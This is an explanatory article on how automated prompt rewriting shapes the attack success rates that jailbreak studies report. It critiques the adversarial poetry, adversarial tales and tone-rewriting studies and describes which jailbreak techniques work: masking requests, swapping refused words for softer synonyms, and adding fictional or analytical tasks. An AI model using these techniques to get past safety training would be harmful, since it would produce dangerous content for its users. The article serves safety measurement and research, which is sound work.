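# How automated prompt rewriting affects the findings of jailbreak studies

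## What happens between a harmful test prompt and a reported attack success rate?

In automated prompt rewriting, a language model rewords test requests before researchers send them to another language model. Safety researchers use it to learn whether a model that refuses a harmful request in plain words will answer it in verse, in a pleading tone or as a paraphrase. They report how often the rewording works as an attack success rate, usually a percentage, and tend to attribute the result to the style. The rate also depends on the rewording model, its instructions and the steps around it, because these shape the prompts.

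Such tests exist because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A model first learns from a large body of text, some of it dangerous, and its developer then trains it to decline requests for harmful help. Much of this refusal training uses human feedback, in which annotators rate the model's replies and the training favours the kinds they rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. Newer methods aim for more than a bare refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training behind OpenAI's GPT-5 that rewards safe and useful replies, replacing a yes-or-no decision about the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of steering models towards constructive refusals, describes a wider shift to explanations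 and safer alternatives. A safe reply may therefore look like partial help, which makes it harder to tell when an attack has worked.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past these safeguards and draw out content that the model would otherwise withhold. Red teaming is the broader practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Much of it is now automated, including 190 of the 228 exercises and methods reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Red teaming traditionally supplied examples of weaknesses, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers increasingly use it to produce numbers. They then use those numbers to rank models and attacks.

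### The attack transformation pipeline

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for recipes, and a researcher wants to know whether it still refuses when the request is written as a poem. The test request is "Explain how to bake a layer cake." *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, similarly uses a poem about a baker as a harmless substitute for the poems it withholds. The attack transformation pipeline is the whole procedure that turns the cake request into the text the model receives.

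A base prompt, which some benchmarks call a seed prompt, is the harmful request in its original wording. Researchers choose which collection to take base prompts from, how many to take and which kinds of harm to cover. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) uses 512 requests drawn at random from three public datasets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 264 base prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories. These were selected after the researchers screened candidates on several models and people reviewed how suitable each one was for transformation. That review probably removed requests that rewriters handle badly, so an attack success rate measured on the remaining prompts may not hold for harmful requests in general.

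The rewriter, which can be a model, a template or a person, then turns the base prompt into an attack prompt. A researcher who uses a model gives it a meta-prompt, a set of instructions that might ask for a poem and forbid any change of meaning. The researcher also chooses the model's sampling settings and the number of drafts, and may add a few poems as style examples. Feffer and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of their attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, because it refused to write attacks with reasoning on. Given the cake request, one rewriter might return eight lines about an apprentice who begs a master baker for the method, and another might return a limerick that lists the ingredients. These poems differ in length, setting and how explicit the request is.

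Many pipelines then filter the rewrites. A person or a model checks whether each poem preserves the original prompt, by a standard the researcher chooses. A poem that asks for the history of cakes instead of a recipe would pass a check on topic but fail a check on the request. The researcher also decides whether to discard or replace a poem that fails, and whether to drop its prose original from the comparison if the poem is discarded. Some filters try the poems on a model and keep only those that jailbreak it, which selects for success before the test begins.

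Researchers may then add wrapper text around the poem. This is fixed wording used with every attack prompt, such as a system message or an instruction about how the reply should open. Papers often omit such details. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks from their papers, found that small mismatches in prompt structure or retry logic can lower an attack's measured success. For one attack, the rebuilt logic matched the original, and the remaining gap in measured success probably came from message formatting, default limits on reply length and the way a two-step rewriting process assembled its text.

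The finished prompt goes to the target, the model whose safety behaviour the study tests. The target's settings also affect the results. Panda and Rai set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0 and cut replies off at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran two of their three targets at 0.8, the default of the software they used. A target gives much the same reply every time at 0, but at 0.8 it can refuse a prompt on the first try and answer it on the second.

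A judge then decides whether the reply counts as harmful compliance. Nguyen and colleagues compare three kinds of judge: a search for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that follows written criteria. If the judge gives a score, researchers must also choose the threshold for success; Feffer and colleagues counted 6 or more out of 10. In Panda and Rai's study, GPT-4.1 both wrote the model-generated rewrites and judged the replies. The result also depends on whether the reply is judged against the base prompt or the rewritten one. Chouldechova and colleagues define success with respect to the base prompt. By that definition, the attack fails if the target answers the apprentice's poem with an account of a baker's morning but doesn't explain how to bake a cake.

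Last comes the arithmetic. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of base prompts for which the judge finds that the attack succeeded, under a stated counting rule. With one try for each of n base prompts,

ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)],

where Pᵢ is a base prompt, Rᵢ is the target's reply to the attack prompt made from it, and J is 1 if the judge sees harmful compliance and 0 if not. If 30 of 200 forbidden recipes come out, the ASR is 15%. The counting rule says how several tries on one base prompt become a single success or failure, for instance by accepting any success in twenty. Under such a rule the ASR is a fraction of requests and not of replies, a point that Nguyen and colleagues make explicit. Bisconti and colleagues define it as the share of outputs labelled unsafe. The two definitions agree for a single target when every base prompt yields one attack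 prompt and one reply.

### Four kinds of rewriting

The rewriter has the most freedom of any stage, and studies fill the role in four ways.

A fixed template is a piece of text with a gap for the request. Panda and Rai wrote templates for eleven tones, among them fearful, polite and threatening, and inserted each harmful instruction into them. This keeps the request's wording intact. But the same few sentences surround every request, so a high ASR may be due more to those sentences than to fear or politeness in general.

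In single-pass rewriting, a model receives the base prompt and the meta-prompt and writes a new version without seeing how the target responds. Panda and Rai also did this, using GPT-4.1 and the same eleven tones, so their study has two rewriters for each nominal style. The wording varies from request to request and reads more naturally, but it also reflects the rewriting model's habits, such as a tendency to add backstory or soften blunt words. A single-pass method can still produce several versions of a request. In one attack in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a model paraphrased each request with five persuasion techniques, and the attack then selected among the five results.

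Iterative rewriting uses the target's replies to revise the prompt. A common method is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which an attacking model proposes a prompt, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacking model revises the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR with three parallel lines of revision and up to three rounds in each, so the target could give up to nine replies to a single request. In another of their attacks, the target itself rewrote the prompt, over as many as 25 replies. Because the final prompt depends partly on the target, two targets will usually face different prompts. If revision removes the rhyme because it does not help, the label "verse" no longer describes the prompt the target received.

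People also write attack prompts by hand. Bisconti and colleagues wrote twenty poems in English and Italian before they automated the process. A human writer can bring skill and private intuitions about what tends to work, and researchers cannot rerun the same writer with one instruction changed. Human writers also have something like a meta-prompt. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red teamers typically open with an objective, may suggest strategies and topics, and often set out what not to do.

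### What an attack success rate estimates

All of these procedures turn one piece of text into another. *h4rm3l* (2024), a programming language for describing jailbreaks, represents templates, translations and persuasive rephrasings as string transformations that a researcher can chain together. Chouldechova and colleagues start from the same idea and ask what the resulting attack success rate measures.

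In their account, an attack is a transformation τ that maps a base prompt P to a new prompt P′. Sending the prompt unchanged is the special case in which τ does nothing. A jailbreaking method is a process that produces transformations. It constructs them using a system, a set of prompts and a judge, any of which may differ from the target, prompts and judge of the final test. Turning the cake request into one particular eight-line poem is a transformation, while the rewriter, its meta-prompt and its examples are part of the method. Many different transformations turn a prompt into verse, and many different methods can produce them. An ASR always comes from particular transformations, so a claim about verse in general goes beyond what was measured.

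How far it may reach depends on what the ASR is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define that quantity, the estimand, before they measure it, by means of a threat model with three parts. One is a criterion s for what truly counts as success, which an ideal expert would apply. Another is a distribution of goals, the population of harmful requests from which the base prompts stand as a sample. The last is a set of conditions on the attack, such as what the attacker knows, which resources the attacker has and whether the attack may adapt to the target. For one try with a given transformation, the estimand is the probability

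α = Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1],

where L is the target and P is a request drawn at random from the population. The ASR is an estimate of α that puts an actual judge in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of the population.

To show why this matters for comparisons, the paper borrows a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. Concluding that the new treatment is superior means generalizing from the trial to future patients and assuming that three-year survival is a good sign of superiority. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, a larger trial would not make the conclusion valid, because the two numbers would estimate different things.

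Chouldechova and colleagues derive from this two conditions for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be worth comparing for the claim at hand, which the mismatched survival rates are not. Measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its estimand. A precise criterion can still be a poor account of harm. The paper's example is a rule that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. The choice of base prompts can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten requests that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activity. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the provider's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless. A judge that errs more often on some kinds of reply than on others also undermines validity, even when a study applies it identically throughout.

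Rewriting can undermine both validity and coherence. If a poem no longer asks for what the base prompt asked for, validity suffers because the judge scores replies to a different request. Whether the comparison is coherent depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Comparing the success rates of the rewriter's poems and the original prompts is a suitable way to measure how much safety a target model loses under the whole pipeline, but not to isolate the effect of verse.

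### Style effects, rewriter effects and confounders

A confounder changes along with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. When a study compares verse with the original prose, the rewriter is a confounder. The person who compiled the dataset wrote "Explain how to bake a layer cake", but a language model wrote the poem, so the two prompts differ in writer as well as style. The model may have lengthened the request, added a character such as an apprentice, or replaced a blunt verb with a gentle one, and none of these changes requires verse. Filtering only the poems or allowing them more attempts adds further confounders.

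Two definitions keep these influences apart. The style effect is the change in ASR caused by the style itself, with the request and the rewriter held fixed. The rewriter effect is the change in ASR caused by passing a prompt through a given rewriter, whatever style the researcher asks for. Imagine a third version of the cake request, a neutral rewrite, which the same rewriter produces with no instruction to change the style. The gap that a verse study reports then splits into two parts:

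ASR(verse) − ASR(original) = [ASR(verse) − ASR(neutral)] + [ASR(neutral) − ASR(original)].

If the neutral rewrite differs from the poem only in style, the difference in success rate between the two is the style effect, and the difference between the neutral rewrite and the original prompt is the rewriter effect. In a hypothetical study, the original prompts succeed 10% of the time and the poems 40%. If neutral rewrites succeed 12% of the time, style accounts for 28 of the 30 percentage points. If they succeed 35% of the time, it accounts for only 5. The study's two published figures would be the same in both cases. The rewriter effect can also be negative, when a clumsy paraphrase makes a request easier to refuse, and the reported gap then understates the style effect.

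Pairing each poem with its original does not remove the problem, because the two versions make the same request but have different writers. Bisconti and colleagues wrote that their design "isolates the contribution of literary structure". It holds the intended request, the target and the judge constant, but the prose prompts never went through the rewriter. Maple and colleagues also pair base prompts with transformed versions, and the design suits their purpose. Their measure, the resilience gap, is the share of safe replies to the base prompts minus the share under attack. It measures how far a system's safety drops under attack, not how much any one ingredient contributes to the drop.

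To attribute a result to one part of the pipeline, a study has to vary that part and keep the rest fixed. Feffer and colleagues did this for the wording of red-teaming instructions. They combined each of five real instruction texts with three areas of risk and three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. They gave every version to the same attacking model and used the same refinement procedure, sampling settings and judge. They used only one attacker in the main experiment so that differences between the versions could not come from a change of attacker.

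## What did the adversarial poetry studies change besides the style?

Adversarial poetry means putting a harmful request into verse so that a model will answer it. Bisconti and colleagues introduced the technique under that name in November 2025 and concluded that "stylistic variation alone can circumvent contemporary safety mechanisms". In their main experiment, however, a rewriter produced the verse using instructions and examples, and the prose prompts went through no comparable step. Later papers from the same group, Icaro Lab in Rome, contain much of the evidence on how much this difference mattered.

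### Twenty poems and 1,200 conversions

In the first of the study's two parts, the team wrote twenty poems by hand, each a short scene that ends in one explicit instruction. The instructions concern cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. The team sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers, and 62% of the replies were unsafe. Fifteen models gave unsafe replies to at least 70% of the poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all twenty, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

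Bisconti and colleagues report no success rate for the same twenty requests in prose, so the 62% does not measure what verse adds. They also call the poems the "Top 20" curated prompts in a caption, which may mean they chose them from a larger set. If they chose the poems that succeeded most often, 62% is too high an estimate for hand-written verse in general.

The second part does compare the poems with prose. It uses 1,200 English prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate safety benchmark, split evenly across twelve hazard categories. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, turned each prompt into verse in a single pass, using the same meta-prompt each time. All 25 models then received both the originals and the poems, producing about 60,000 replies. Three judge models voted on each reply, and people reviewed cases where the judges disagreed.

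The average ASR rose by 35 percentage points, from 8.08% for the prose to 43.07% for the verse, about a fivefold increase. By provider, the increase ranged from 3 points for Anthropic to 62 for DeepSeek. The paper's most quoted figure, an ASR "up to 18 times higher" in verse, seems to come from a single model, Qwen3-Max, whose ASR rose from 2.93% to 55.44%.

The 62% result for handcrafted verse and the 43% result for machine-converted verse come from different requests, so they don't directly compare human and machine writing. The handcrafted set has twenty prompts in English and Italian, covering four areas of risk, while the machine-converted set has 1,200 prompts in English only, covering twelve hazards. Landymore's news article about the study, *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, nevertheless described the machine's conversions as less effective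 than the handcrafted verse.

The mix of hazards explains part of the gap. Six of the twenty poems concern cyber offence, which is not a separate category in AILuminate, and they succeeded 78% of the time on average. The seven poems listed under CBRN in the results averaged 53%, while DeepSeek-R1's poems succeeded 45% of the time in the nearest AILuminate category, indiscriminate weapons. The gap therefore shrinks from 19 points to about 7 for roughly similar hazards, though the individual requests still differ. To compare the writers, the team and DeepSeek-R1 would have to turn the same requests into verse.

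The order of the models also depends on which poems they receive, as these results from the study show.

| Target | Original prose (%) | Verse by DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Hand-written poems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.9 | 55.4 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8 | 8.9 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 45 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7.8 | 35.6 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 35 |
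| Grok 4 | 16.0 | 34.4 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 | 62 |

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b complied with 50% of the hand-written poems and xAI's Grok 4 with 35%, but on the converted prompts the rates were 8.9% and 34.4%. The 15-point gap on the hand-written poems amounts to three poems out of twenty, so it could be chance. The fall in gpt-oss-120b's own rate is too large to be chance, because a model that complied with 8.9% of such requests would almost never comply with ten out of twenty. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 tie on the hand-written poems but are 29 points apart on the converted prompts. A claim that one model resists verse better than another therefore holds only for the poems tested.

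DeepSeek-R1 wrote the converted poems and was also one of the targets and one of the three judges. Because the study used only one rewriter, its data cannot establish how much of each model's ASR gain depends on who wrote the verse. A model might find verse unusually easy to decode if it or a closely related model wrote it, and DeepSeek's models did show the largest gain of any provider. But DeepSeek-R1's own ASR rose by 54 points, less than that of seven other models, five of them from other providers, which does not suggest a simple advantage for self-written prompts.

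Bisconti and colleagues describe their conversions of prompts into poems as "one particular operationalization of poetic style" in their limitations, and accept that other pipelines, or human poets, might produce effects of a different size. They also acknowledge that they did not isolate which parts of a poem weaken refusals.

### The rewriter's instructions

According to the 2025 paper, the researchers used a meta-prompt to instruct DeepSeek-R1 to write verse that used imagery, metaphor or rhythm and preserved the original prompt's intent and hazard category. They included five of the hand-written poems as examples of style and told the model not to borrow their content, or to enrich or optimize the harmful material. Afterwards they checked that each poem still belonged to its original hazard category, and discarded fewer than 1%. On this description, DeepSeek-R1 changed the style of the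 prompts and largely preserved their meaning.

The five example poems added a structure as well as verse. Each sets a scene and then gives a clear instruction, though a poem doesn't have to end with an instruction. The team used the meta-prompt to ask DeepSeek-R1 to keep this structure. Because the converted poems imitate the team's own, the success of both sets is weaker evidence about poetry in general than the success of two independent sets would be.

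In May 2026 the group published a template for such conversions in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a paper that tries to explain why literary jailbreaks work. Its appendix prints the instructions DeepSeek-R1 received for turning AILuminate prompts into verse. They tell the model to "mask the original request", bring out the harm in it, ask for practical guidance and have the poem specify something about the form of the reply. The template fits the earlier description in mentioning that the original intent should be preserved and in telling the rewriter to ignore the harmful content of the examples. But the printed text does not ban enriching or optimizing the harmful material.

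These instructions could raise the attack success rate in any style. A rewriter told to mask a request will probably replace blunt words with oblique ones in prose as well as in verse. A request for practical guidance may also get a more detailed answer than a vague base prompt, and the judges counted steps and technical details as signs of an unsafe reply. A neutral rewrite made under the same instructions, except for the verse requirement, would contain these changes too, so they are part of the rewriter effect.

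We can only infer whether the template produced the 2025 results. Both papers describe 1,200 poems that DeepSeek-R1 made from AILuminate prompts using a standardized meta-prompt. They use the same three judge models, and eight of the later paper's nine authors also co-wrote the earlier one. The poems are therefore probably the same, but Sorokoletova and colleagues do not say so, and some details differ. Their dataset has 1,197 prose prompts instead of 1,200, and the template shows four example poems instead of five. The team may have shortened the template for print or revised it between the papers. If it is the original, the 2025 paper omitted the instructions that matter most for interpreting its results. If it is a revision, the problem still affects the later paper's comparison of verse and prose.

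### Which parts of a poem matter

The label "poetry" may describe the prompts too narrowly. Matteo Prandi, a co-author of the 2025 study, told *The Verge* in an interview quoted by Landymore that the attack was "not just about making it rhyme" and that some poetic structures worked better than others. He suggested that "adversarial riddles" would have been a more accurate name. A riddle conceals its subject, and it can do so in prose.

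Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, makes a similar complaint from literary studies. The paper is a commentary with no experiment. Queiroz objects that Bisconti and colleagues treated "poeticity" as a single global property and did not specify metre, rhyme, rhythm or line breaks, or control how complex the vocabulary was. The poems might therefore have succeeded because they were verse, or merely because they were more complex or less familiar than the original text. Queiroz proposes experiments in Portuguese that fix the metre and stress pattern of each line, and also suggests trying experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce. Queiroz presents such prose as a potentially stronger attack, but it would also be a useful comparison because it is unfamiliar without being verse.

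Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested the parts of a poem separately on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model small enough for the team to run on its own hardware. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose originals and listed poetic devices, including alliteration, archaic vocabulary, inverted word order, rhyme, metre, stanza form and figurative language. They removed each device from poems that had drawn unsafe replies and added it to prose that had drawn safe ones. They counted a device as a cause only if these edits consistently changed the safety label.

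No single device met that standard. Editing one device changed about 16% of the labels on average, in both directions. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. The team examined those seven cases and found that word substitutions, rather than the rhyme itself, were the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that safety training typically teaches models to refuse with synonyms that the model did not refuse.

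The team then tested vocabulary directly. Moving the harmful terms from the prose prompts into the matching poems changed the safety labels, but swapping in fairly neutral terms did not. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks need both accumulated irregularities in style and softer words in place of explicit ones. Since softer words can appear in prose as easily as in verse, researchers who compare poems only with the original prompts will attribute the effect of those words to the poetry.

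The evidence is thin, though. It comes from 30 pairs and one model, and the devices overlap, since changing the rhyme also disturbs rhythm and syntax. The paper reports no control edits of similar size that left the poetic devices alone, so some of the 16% may come from rewording of any kind. Rewording can have such an effect. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that 5 to 13% of requests went from a safe to an unsafe reply under at least one of four rewordings, most of them made without a language model. However, no single rewording raised unsafe replies across all five models.

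The poems are also longer than the prose prompts, averaging 3.3 times the length in the main dataset of Sorokoletova and colleagues. Verse doesn't have to be long, so the extra words probably come from the scene-setting that the example poems encouraged. These words may themselves affect whether a model complies, because they surround the request with harmless text. Testing a long prose version of each request would show whether they do.

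The gap in authorship also complicates the paper's main analysis, which concerns attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. The team recorded these weights while Qwen3-14B answered and trained simple classifiers on them. One classifier told poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others, trained to tell safe from unsafe replies within each format, were right only about two-thirds of the time. The team infers that the model recognizes verse well and that this recognition is largely separate from its detection of harm.

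But DeepSeek-R1 wrote every poem in the dataset and none of the prose, so the first classifier could have learned to recognize DeepSeek-R1's habits as well as verse. Its strongest cue was attention to punctuation, which could reflect either the verse or those habits. The team did limit the influence of length by averaging the attention within each type of word or punctuation mark.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also used a smaller dataset of 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts to calibrate their methods, and its results look quite different from those of the main set. People labelled the replies to these pairs, while the three judge models, with human checks, labelled the replies in the main set.

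| Dataset (target: Qwen3-14B) | Unsafe replies to prose | Unsafe replies to verse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 calibration pairs | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Main dataset | 125 of 1,197 (10.4%) | 563 of 1,200 (46.9%) |

Verse raised the rate of unsafe replies by 5 percentage points in the calibration pairs and by 36 in the main dataset. Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse had no effect, since 7 unsafe replies to verse out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. The prose result is more informative. Six of the 20 prose replies were unsafe, and a count at least that high would occur in only about one in 70 samples if the true rate were 10.4%, as in the main dataset. The model was therefore probably more willing to answer the calibration requests even in prose, and a comparison that starts at 30% can give a very different result from one that starts at 10%.

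The calibration pairs cover the same four risk areas as the twenty hand-written poems of 2025. They may well be those poems with prose versions added, though the paper does not identify them that way. If so, they provide the prose comparison that the 2025 study lacked, and the poems did only slightly better than the prose on this one model.

### Stories, sermons and added tasks

In its next studies, Icaro Lab changed the task as well as the style. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories by hand. In each prompt, the story is followed by an instruction to analyse its plot using the method of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who broke folktales down into a fixed sequence of functions. The ASR across 26 models was 71.3%, ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout.

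The team predicted that the tales would succeed more often than direct requests or ordinary fiction with the same meaning, but it reports results for neither, so the size of any improvement is unknown. It is also unclear which tales the 71.3% rate covers. The team gives it as the rate for all 40 tales in the results by model, but as the rate for the "top 10 performing prompts" in the breakdowns by provider and by risk. A rate for only the ten most successful tales would not show how tales perform in general.

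The stories also contain the harmful procedure, which the target then has to identify and elaborate. A reply that only restates the prompt could therefore count as unsafe, which can't happen with a direct request because it contains no procedure to restate. In their discussion, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues accept that the stories combine the change of style with a fictional frame and an analytical task.

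The tales changed the ranking of the models again. GPT-5 nano, which had given no unsafe replies to the twenty poems, gave unsafe replies to 38% of the tales. GPT-5 mini's rate rose from 5% to 35%. The 2025 paper suggests that this may be because small models fail to understand the request in a metaphorical poem. If so, a low ASR on verse partly reflects poor comprehension, and a prompt that is easier to follow will remove the apparent safety.

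In April 2026 the group automated this approach. For *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate by five methods. One method produces the cyberpunk tale. The others produce a text in bureaucratic language, a text with the request scattered through it, a scholastic debate in archaic theological terms, and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the original requests had an ASR of 3.84%, while the rewritten ones ranged from 36.8% for the memoir to about 65% for the scholastic debate.

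Galisai and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of "stylistic robustness", the ability to refuse a harmful request however it is worded. But each method combines a style with its own task. The memoir comes with a request for psychoanalysis, the theological text with a debate to resolve, and the bureaucratic text with a translation exercise. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the disguised request, and the team then inserted it into a fixed template that set the task. The 28-point difference between the weakest and strongest methods could therefore reflect the prose, the task, the template or DeepSeek-V3.2's skill at each genre. Testing a plain-prose request in the same template would have shown how much the task contributes.

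A rough comparison with the poetry study suggests that the tasks may matter a good deal. Both studies draw their requests from the same benchmark and use DeepSeek models as rewriters. At least five models appear in both, and all five gave unsafe replies more often to the humanities prompts than to the converted poems. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0.6% on the poems to 25.5% on the humanities prompts, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 8.9% to 55.6%. Llama 4 Scout had the smallest rise of the five, from 49.6% to 61.5%. The rewriting model, the meta-prompt and the judges changed along with the styles and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tasks. Still, it shows that a model can almost always resist prompts in one literary style and often fail against those in another, so it is hard to defend the idea of a single "literary" or "stylistic" effect.

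DeepSeek-V3.2 served as rewriter, target and judge, as DeepSeek-R1 had before it. The judges saw only the target's reply, not the request that prompted it, and had instructions to label uncertain cases unsafe. That rule may affect the two sides of the comparison unequally, because a long interpretation of a theological text leaves more room for doubt than a flat refusal of a direct request.

### The argument from breadth

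Bisconti and colleagues consider the breadth of the effect the best evidence of a real weakness. Verse raised the attack success rate for all nine providers and for 24 of the 25 models. The rate also rose in all twelve hazard categories, from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote each poem in one pass, without seeing how any target responded, and each poem got one try per target. The average increase was 35 points, compared with the 20 that Bisconti and colleagues cite for MLCommons' own set of jailbreak techniques, though they caution that the two evaluations used different judging systems.

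They argue from this that the problem is how developers train models to refuse. Safety training relies mostly on requests in ordinary prose, but models can understand a much wider range of language. A model may therefore understand a request in verse well enough to answer it without recognizing that it should refuse. Researchers call this mismatched generalization. Galisai and colleagues conclude something similar from their benchmark. They argue that models should refuse based on the user's goal, but that current models seem to depend too much on familiar wording.

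Much of this argument holds whichever change to the prompts caused the effect. An attacker with access to one open-weight model and one meta-prompt could raise the rate of unsafe replies from 8% to 43% on average, and developers have reason to fix that even if rhyme and metre played no part. A weakness shared by so many models also can't be due to one company's training method or to a poor filter for one kind of harm. But the size of the increase varied a great deal. The rate rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 3 for Anthropic's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose.

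The breadth of the effect is much weaker evidence that verse caused it. All 25 models received the same 1,200 poems, which DeepSeek-R1 had rewritten from prose. If DeepSeek-R1 habitually replaced blunt words with gentler ones, or turned vague questions into requests for practical guidance, those changes would have reached every model in every hazard category, and the effect would have looked just as broad. The hand-written poems also succeeded often, which is some evidence against an explanation based on DeepSeek-R1 alone. But they served as the pattern for DeepSeek-R1's verse, and the 2025 study doesn't report how often the same requests would have succeeded in prose.

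## How much does the result change when a different method or model does the rewriting?

The poetry experiment used only one rewriter. A better test has two rewriters put the same requests into the same styles, as Panda and Rai did in November 2025 with eleven tones. Other researchers have kept the attack method fixed and changed the model that writes the prompts. In both kinds of study, the attack success rate can change by tens of percentage points even though the style or attack keeps the same name.

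### Eleven tones from two rewriters

Panda and Rai drew 200 requests from the HarmBench dataset and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They tested sixteen target models on the original requests, the templated versions and GPT-4.1's rewrites. The last column of the table comes from a further test, in which GPT-4.1 rephrased styled prompts in a neutral tone.

| Target and dataset | Original (%) | Templates (%) | GPT-4.1 rewrites (%) | Neutralized (%) |
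|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16, HarmBench | 10.4 | 19.8 | 36.1 | 11.0 |
| Average of 16, MultiJail | 4.9 | 19.8 | 28.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of 16, JailbreakHub | 32.1 | 45.4 | 48.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HarmBench | 10.5 | 23.5 | 63.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, JailbreakHub | 59.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 3.8 | 20.5 | 16.7 | 0.6 |
| Command R+, JailbreakHub | 51.9 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 16.6 |

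A study that used only the templates to rewrite the prompts would have concluded that the eleven tones raise Llama-3.3-70B's attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench by 13 points. If it had used only GPT-4.1 instead, it would have concluded that the tones raise the ASR by 52.5 points.

Panda and Rai conclude that GPT-4.1's rewrites "consistently outperform" the templates. The rewrites did better in 39 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and the templates did better in the other nine. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The one for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is a difference of 6 requests out of 156, though the one for Command R+ is larger, at 19 requests. GPT-4.1's average advantage also varied by dataset, from 16 points on HarmBench to 9 on MultiJail and 3 on JailbreakHub, so no single correction for the rewriter would convert a template result into a GPT-4.1 result.

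Unlike the templates, GPT-4.1 can also change how direct a request is. In the worked example that Panda and Rai gave it, the fearful version turns a direct question into a hypothetical one about what someone else might do. Fear doesn't require that change, and the fearful template keeps the question direct. The curious and compassionate versions in the example are also impersonal. These three tones had the highest success rates on HarmBench, and indirect phrasing may explain part of their lead, though Panda and Rai don't state which rewriter the rates for each tone cover.

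### What the 57-point increase measures

The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 57 points, from Llama-3.2-3B on HarmBench (7.0% to 64.5%). The rates for individual tones are far lower than those in the main results, so this increase does not show the effect of putting a request into a single tone. On HarmBench, the most successful tone, curious, had an average ASR of 13.8% across the models, and the average for all eleven tones was 7.4%. In the main results, the ASR was 19.8% with template rewrites and 36.1% with GPT-4.1 rewrites. A typical single tone seems to have done slightly worse than the original wording, which succeeded 10.4% of the time.

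The most likely explanation is that the main results count a request as a success if any of its eleven versions succeeded. This is an inference, because Panda and Rai never state the rule. They define the ASR as the number of unethical responses divided by the number of prompts, which fits this rule but doesn't confirm it. But in their discussion, they write that the largest increases show that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the safeguards.

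The reported rates support the same conclusion. All 32 styled rates for HarmBench are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if each of 200 requests counted once. Rates calculated from 2,200 separate replies would almost never all be multiples of 0.5%. The original wording may also have counted as one of the tries, because none of the 96 styled rates in the main results is lower than the matching original rate. Reporting only each model's best tone would also produce multiples of 0.5%, but that would still mean picking the best of eleven results.

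If the inference is right, the 57-point increase is the difference between eleven tries and one, so much of it could come from the extra tries. The comparison between templates and GPT-4.1 is fairer because both had eleven tries, but it still favours whichever rewriter produces more varied prompts. Eleven prompts that fail on different requests will together succeed on more of them than eleven similar prompts. GPT-4.1 could therefore beat the templates even if its prompts were no better on average.

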